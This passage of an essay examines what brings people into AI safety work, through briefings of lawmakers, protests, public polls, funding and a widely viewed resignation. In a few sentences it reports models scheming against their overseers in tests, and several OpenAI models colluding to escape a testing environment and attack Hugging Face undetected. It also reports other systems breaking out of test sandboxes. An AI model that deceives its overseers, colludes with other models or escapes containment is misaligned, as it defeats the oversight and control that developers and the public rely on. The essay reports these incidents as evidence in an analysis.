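A fellowship could run an experiment to separate the two kinds of difficulty. It could randomly assign potential applicants to see an advertisement asking for either exceptional talent or persistence, with either a long or a short case for the work. If the wording about talent changed who applied and the length of the case did not, perceived difficulty would be the bigger obstacle.

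### Argument, occupation and network

Sociologists have a theory of how new fields like these gain members. Frickel and Gross (2005), in *A general theory of scientific/intellectual movements*, study collective efforts to pursue a research programme that others in the same field resist. They propose that such movements do better under four conditions:

- respected people are dissatisfied with the prevailing ideas
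- the movement has access to money, jobs and prestige
- its members regularly meet potential recruits
- they present their ideas in a way that fits what people in the field already care about.

Conceptual difficulty matters mainly for the last condition, and even there an argument can fit its audience without being simple. MIRI's work on logic was difficult, but it suited people who already loved logic. *Concrete Problems* suited machine learning researchers because it gave them experiments to run, and the Boston doctors appealed to other doctors by writing about patients they could not treat. In each case the argument mattered because of its audience's occupation.

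The third condition is about networks. Understanding Society's *Mechanisms and intellectual movements* (2014) lists laboratories, conferences, research retreats and academic departments as the meeting places Frickel and Gross have in mind. The atomic scientists organised laboratory by laboratory, and AI ethics developed around conferences. MIRI's workshops and MATS serve the same purpose, so AI safety's dependence on personal contact is not in itself a sign that its ideas are unusually hard to absorb.

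Frickel told Muehlhauser that scientists are largely mistaken to believe that the best new ideas drive science. He thinks an idea must be good to win, but its supporters must also build networks and alliances. The history of AI safety fits this fairly well. The classic argument existed in the early 2000s, but the field grew quickly only after funders, laboratories and established researchers supported it, though capable AI arrived in the same period.

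Disarmament, climate research and AI ethics had simple entry arguments, but the people who worked in them still did not resemble the general public. Occupation largely determined who could do the work or speak with authority, and networks brought those people together. Simplicity seems to have had more effect on how many people outside the profession joined the movement. Millions of people have marched about nuclear weapons or the climate, whereas AI safety in its first two decades had hardly any supporters who were not potential researchers, donors or organisers.

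Simple arguments and visible harm go together in these cases, so either could explain the broader support. Understanding Society criticizes Frickel and Gross's theory for a similar weakness, since it identifies conditions that accompany success but explains little about how each one works. A better comparison for AI safety would be a danger that scientists predicted from theory before anyone could see the damage. Ozone depletion comes close. In 1974 two chemists argued that gases from spray cans would destroy the ozone layer, and the United States banned most such sprays in 1978, seven years before scientists reported the hole over Antarctica. The public did not need to see the damage first, but the argument had few steps, and giving up spray cans required little sacrifice.

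## 2023 to 2026: shorter arguments and new kinds of entrant

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published the *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence in which AI scientists and company heads called reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. As an argument for entering a field, it was even shorter than the chemists' case against spray cans. In September 2025 a popular book set out the whole argument for readers without the usual background. By 2026 advocates could also point to real AI systems that had escaped from their developers' tests.

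If conceptual difficulty had kept most people out, these changes should have brought in people unlike the earlier recruits, and to some extent they did. But chatbots, pay, funding, news coverage and fear of job losses also changed in the same years, so this is a very rough natural experiment.

### A sentence, a book and some incidents

The statement contains no reasons, so it omits all five steps of the classic argument. Readers instead see the names of its signatories, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists behind modern AI, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Nobody needs technical knowledge to understand the statement, but accepting it on the signatories' word means believing that they are competent and sincere. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports that critics suspect Anthropic and OpenAI of hyping their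 products to raise their valuations and attract regulation that would favour them. Even a one-step argument can therefore select against some people, in this case those who distrust technology companies.

Yudkowsky and Soares kept all five steps in their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, but removed most of the prerequisites. For example, to explain why a trained system may not want what its designers intended, they point out that evolution shaped people to seek energy-rich food, and people then invented sweeteners with almost no energy. The book takes far less time to read than the Sequences, but still several hours.

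Other advocates replace some steps with evidence. García Martínez (2025), in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, recommends a video under two minutes long about tests in which leading models schemed against their overseers. She briefs politicians for ControlAI, which campaigns against developing superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). More dramatic examples followed in 2026. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that several OpenAI models worked together to escape a secure testing space and attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without their developers noticing. Systems at Anthropic and Meta also broke out of test environments and reached the internet.

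| Step of the classic argument | 2023 statement | 2025 book | Observed misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Machines may outperform people | Omitted | Argued | Some evidence, since models have broken into real systems |
| 2. High ability is compatible with almost any goal | Omitted | Argued | Omitted |
| 3. Most goals give reason to gain power and stay switched on | Omitted | Argued | Some evidence, from escapes and deception |
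| 4. Designers find it hard to instil the right goal | Omitted | Argued | Strong evidence |
| 5. A mistake may be irreversible | Omitted | Argued, with a fictional scenario | No evidence so far |

The incidents best support the third and fourth steps, where many of the researchers Gates interviewed had objected that nobody would design a system to behave like that. They don't establish the fifth step. People survived and investigated every incident, so a listener could reasonably conclude that engineers will cope with the next one too.

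García Martínez also argues that AI developers should have to prove their systems safe, just as engineers must show that a bridge can bear its load before anyone drives over it. Drug companies and aircraft makers face similar rules. This argument needs none of the five steps, and someone can agree with it without any opinion about superintelligence. It supports regulation very well but gives people little reason to spend a career on agent foundations.

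### Briefing lawmakers

Between late 2024 and mid-May 2025, García Martínez briefed more than 70 British parliamentarians, usually with a colleague. Just over a third were MPs, about as many were members of the House of Lords, and the rest came from the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. She estimates that 80–85% were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from using a chatbot for simple tasks. One in three of those she met publicly backed ControlAI's campaign.

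Her method depends on the 2023 statement. She tells the politicians what the scientists and executives said in it, hands over the list of names and waits while they read it. She explains why the signatories are worried only then. If she opened with her own claim that AI could cause human extinction, she would have to prove it immediately, without much authority. She quotes Yudkowsky's 2007 advice about inferential distance, avoids jargon, and prefers phrases that a politician can repeat, such as "AI is grown, not built".

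Several listeners still had trouble with the argument. A staff member objected to the first step, telling her that ChatGPT was only good for chicken recipes. One parliamentarian was confident that a company's board would stop any dangerous project. Others assumed that a system would have to be conscious or evil to scheme against anyone. She could answer each point quickly, but every answer made the short version of the argument longer.

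The result is impressive for a 45-minute meeting, especially since staff members and MPs had warned ControlAI that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". The signatures are harder to interpret. There was no comparison group, and the lawmakers had all agreed to a meeting. The campaign text begins with a report of what experts have said, which is accurate even if the experts are wrong. It also includes a claim that superintelligent systems would compromise national and global security, and a call for binding regulation. A politician who mainly wanted regulation could have signed without accepting the argument that AI might cause extinction.

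By February 2026, García Martínez had given 140 introductory briefings, and the campaign had more than 100 supporters. She writes in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that the first ten supporters were the hardest to win, partly because nobody wanted to go first. The number then rose steadily to 40 or 50. After that, supporters began introducing their colleagues, meetings became easier to arrange, and politicians ControlAI had never contacted took up the issue.

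This pattern is good evidence that networks mattered. ControlAI had improved its explanation early on, but that cannot have persuaded people who never heard it from ControlAI. They were probably following colleagues they trusted. García Martínez also credits the speed of visible progress and sexualised deepfakes, which made harm from AI a political issue.

She had expected meetings to vary by political party, but they varied more by whether the lawmaker had a background in computer science, an interest in problems such as climate change that need many countries to cooperate, or a child working in technology. These are one person's impressions, but they suggest that prerequisites still made the conversation easier. Understanding the problem was also only part of the task, and one parliamentarian interrupted her to ask what they could do about it.

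American lawmakers often start from concerns that have little to do with the classic argument. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), from Rep. Min's office, describes an April discussion in which one congressman worried about federal staff giving sensitive data to chatbots, and another about AI-generated pornography using people's likenesses. IAPP reports that after the attack on Hugging Face, Senator Josh Hawley sent OpenAI 16 questions about it. Because the attack had already happened, he could demand answers without first arguing that it was possible.

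### What persuades the public

Larger experiments have tested even shorter messages on the public. In 2025 the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi reported three online experiments with 10,800 people in total. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a possible catastrophe, described its present effects on society or emphasised its benefits. The catastrophe headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe without reducing their concern about present harms. Respondents remained much more concerned about present harms than about catastrophe.

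A headline can therefore change people's views a little without taking them through the steps of the argument. It doesn't make extinction their main concern, and a survey taken minutes later can't show whether any of them go on to get involved. Soares's lecture at Harvard had a larger effect, but his audience had chosen to spend an evening on the subject.

Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, published in spring 2026, cites a 2025 Seismic Foundation poll in which extinction came last among worries about AI in every demographic group. Job loss, cyberattacks and mass surveillance ranked relatively high. Women were more than twice as concerned about AI as men, yet few women work in AI safety. If concern were the main requirement for joining, the field would have more women than men.

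In *Feel powerless about AI risk*, Wiblin (2026) writes that by late 2026 most people in several rich countries thought AI was advancing dangerously fast. He thought they lacked a sense of urgency, since the issue was not yet extremely important to them. After years of giving careers advice at 80,000 Hours, he was now suggesting projects for the many people who couldn't change jobs.

### The campaigners

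Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI in the same month as the one-sentence statement, to campaign for a halt to the development of the most advanced AI. After two years, PauseAI had just over 600 members and chapters in 13 countries. It had also received a grant from the Future of Life Institute and was hiring for four paid posts. Few people had joined, even though the case had been available in one sentence throughout those two years and using chatbots had made it more believable, so a short argument was evidently not enough to create a mass movement.

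PauseAI asks different things of its recruits than a research programme does. For its training conference in London, it wanted people who were worried about catastrophic risk and willing to volunteer "real time". As part of its planned expansion, it hoped to hire a press director with experience in public relations and a policy director with expertise in international law. Neither post required knowledge of machine learning, although some knowledge of AI policy would help with the second.

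On 28 February 2026, more than 300 people marched past technology companies' offices in London, in what PauseAI (2026) called the largest protest ever held specifically about AI. Part of the crowd had come through a different argument. One of the other organisers, Pull the Plug, is concerned with AI's present effects on work, communities and the environment, and wants citizens' assemblies to decide how Britain uses AI. The people introduced on its *About Us* page include an editor, a fundraiser and a technician. The group does not rely on the classic argument, so an easier version of that argument does not explain why people join it.

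The San Francisco protest that Transformer describes, held a few weeks later, drew a narrower crowd. Between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people gathered outside Anthropic's office, mostly men and nearly all white. One sign demanded a pause "if you aren't CONSISTENTLY CANDID", a joke about the OpenAI board's explanation for dismissing Sam Altman in 2023. The marchers' demand was simple, but the sign would have baffled anyone who had not followed that dispute.

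Some campaigners started after reading very little about AI risk. John Sherman, a television and video producer in Baltimore, knew nothing about AI until he read an article by Yudkowsky in *TIME* magazine in 2023. He now runs an organisation that explains the risk of extinction to ordinary people. He is the sort of recruit we would expect if the difficulty of the arguments had kept people out. He also already had the skills his new work required.

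Others came from established movements. Vael Gates, who interviewed machine learning researchers, founded the grassroots group Humans in Control in January 2026 and handed it over in August to Jon Warnow, a co-founder of the climate group 350.org. The group wants to recruit students, parents and people from small towns and rural areas, and talks to them about jobs, scams and child safety as well as loss of control. It says it's too early to tell whether volunteers will stay and build their own teams.

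Religious and conservative groups also took up the subject. The organisations behind *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) include the Congress of Christian Leaders and the Institute for Family Studies, as well as teachers' and actors' unions, PauseAI and ControlAI. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter* covered a papal encyclical on AI the same year. These groups already had members and their own reasons to care about families, work or human dignity. Their support widened the coalition but did not necessarily bring many people into AI safety as a field.

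### Outsiders who got in

Singh, who trains video creators to explain AI risk, told Transformer that his parents could understand the danger. He blamed people in the field who treat explaining it to non-technical listeners as an inconvenience. The commentator Anton Leicht objected that a popular movement might add so many other concerns that the resulting laws would not address extinction. He also worried that a badly run campaign would damage the field's reputation for expertise. If advocates simplify the argument by attaching it to data centres and child safety, the people they recruit may reasonably want laws about those issues.

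Readers of Transformer described a barrier that people face after joining. One wrote that ordinary people who join these organisations without accepting the "doom thinking" are "made to feel crazy or ostracized". Another said that outsiders take the courses, volunteer and finally get hired, then find a culture that treats them as intellectually inferior. Anonymous comments can't show how common this is, but these are consistent with the trouble that experienced professionals reported in getting hired.

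Sherman's career in the field is a less clear case. The Center for AI Safety hired him to lead its public engagement and parted with him a little over two weeks later, after clips emerged of him talking about burning down AI laboratories. He said he regretted the wording and had meant that the public would reasonably want to shut AI down. An organisation trying to influence governments would probably have dismissed an insider for the same remark.

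Another reader thought the complaint about excessive theory was out of date, because Anthropic and independent groups had since demonstrated the problems that early researchers predicted. The complaint may be out of date as a criticism of the arguments, but some people accept the evidence and still feel unwelcome.

### One resignation, 115 million views

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. He had spent three years doing research there and at OpenAI, according to PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). He accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported the next day that his post had more than 115 million views. He left two months before he would have received his Anthropic shares, which made it harder to accuse him of promoting the company.

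Earlier warnings from similar people had reached far fewer readers. Lichtenberg (2026) compares three resignations in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*.

| Who resigned | When | Views of the post |
|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike, OpenAI | May 2024 | 6.1 million |
| Mrinank Sharma, Anthropic | February 2026 | about 1 million |
| Jacob Coxon, Anthropic | September 2026 | more than 115 million |

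Coxon's post had about 19 times as many views as Leike's, although Lichtenberg considers the two nearly identical. The difficulty of the argument therefore explains little of the difference. (Views also count people who scrolled past or came back, so they are not a count of readers, let alone of people persuaded.)

Lichtenberg's main explanation is that the public had become angry about data centres. Polls first found majority opposition to them in February and March 2026, and by September 77% of Americans in one survey were worried about electricity prices. He also describes an availability cascade, in which a claim seems more plausible simply because people keep hearing it. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one. It also helped Coxon that senior colleagues publicly backed him and that models had escaped from tests only weeks earlier. On the day he resigned, OpenAI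 announced that one of its models had solved a famous problem about the motion of fluids, as SiliconANGLE reported.

Some readers did act. On 10 September a woman called Courtney started a petition to the US Senate, *Ban Artificial Superintelligence and Pause Advanced AI Development!*, because she was horrified to read that Anthropic researchers were warning of human extinction. It had 645 signatures by 18 September. She relies on the researchers' word and the companies' broken promises to pause, and uses none of the five steps.

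Video creators then copied the form of the 2023 statement. In *#TeamHuman*, Team Human asks people to sign two sentences calling for a global slowdown, and advertises creators with more than 300 million subscribers. The scientists and executives are now "a chorus of experts" in the background, and the familiar faces are video creators. Unlike the 2023 statement, this one includes a specific demand that signers can push for.

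Funding also shifted. In October, Hashim and Irwin (2026) reported in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that the main fund backing candidates opposed to AI regulation had received no donations in the previous quarter, while funds favouring AI safety had become a major force. It's hard to connect this to Coxon, because that quarter ended on 30 September, only three weeks after the resignation. In late November, Gates (2026) wrote in *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers* that grassroots groups remained very underfunded compared with the rest of the field.

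These figures show a surge of attention, but none of them counts new members, job applicants or people who changed career. Researchers could test whether entrants also increased by comparing applications to the same fellowships and campaign groups before and after 8 September, and asking applicants when they first became worried. If applications rose sharply among people who had accepted the argument years earlier, the publicity would have prompted them to act rather than persuaded them.

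### What else changed

The one-sentence statement came out about six months after ChatGPT, so nobody can separate its effect on the public from the chatbot's. Three later cases are more informative, and in each of them something besides the length of the argument made a large difference. PauseAI grew slowly while the statement was already available, ControlAI gained supporters faster once politicians began recruiting each other, and Coxon reached many more people than Leike with much the same message.

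Pay probably explains little about who becomes a campaigner. Joseph Miller, who directs PauseAI UK, put the cost of all its staff and activities at about £100,000 a year, less than many AI engineers earn. Funding matters more because it determines which groups can hire. Anthropic (2026) has given $40 million to Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safeguards. That is roughly 300 times PauseAI UK's yearly budget. A person looking for paid policy work is more likely to find it with a well-funded group than with one like PauseAI UK. More grants may follow, but Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, expects them to depend on AI companies selling shares to the public.

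Fear of losing work can bring people into AI safety without any argument about superintelligence. Unions, actors, and parents worried about their children's schooling all had obvious reasons to sign a declaration about keeping humans in charge. News coverage reached all these groups at once. The shorter argument probably helped by giving them a common text to sign, but most of them would have objected to AI even without Yudkowsky's writing.

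### Researchers changed less

The makeup of research staff seems to have changed less than that of campaigners. Most of the alignment researchers in AE Studio's 2024 survey had joined around the time chatbots made the case easier to believe, yet they were still overwhelmingly men. In 2026, MATS still chose fellows for its experimental track mainly by their research and technical skills. The research side was attracting more people, but there is little sign that they were people like Sherman.

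Policy work falls somewhere in between. A lawyer or former parliamentary assistant can brief politicians without being able to train a model, but has to understand enough to answer their questions. García Martínez cites a 2025 estimate that American AI governance has three researchers for every advocate.

Several of the new campaigners and policy staff were former researchers. Some of García Martínez's colleagues at ControlAI had worked in technical research, and she had to reassure others that their scientific training did not make them unsuited to talking to politicians. Soares once wrote the reading list for aspiring MIRI researchers. By 2026 he was touring with a book for the general public, and in February he and Yudkowsky met Senator Bernie Sanders at MIRI's offices. Moving the other way is much harder, because being convinced by the argument does not give a press officer the skills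 to run interpretability experiments.
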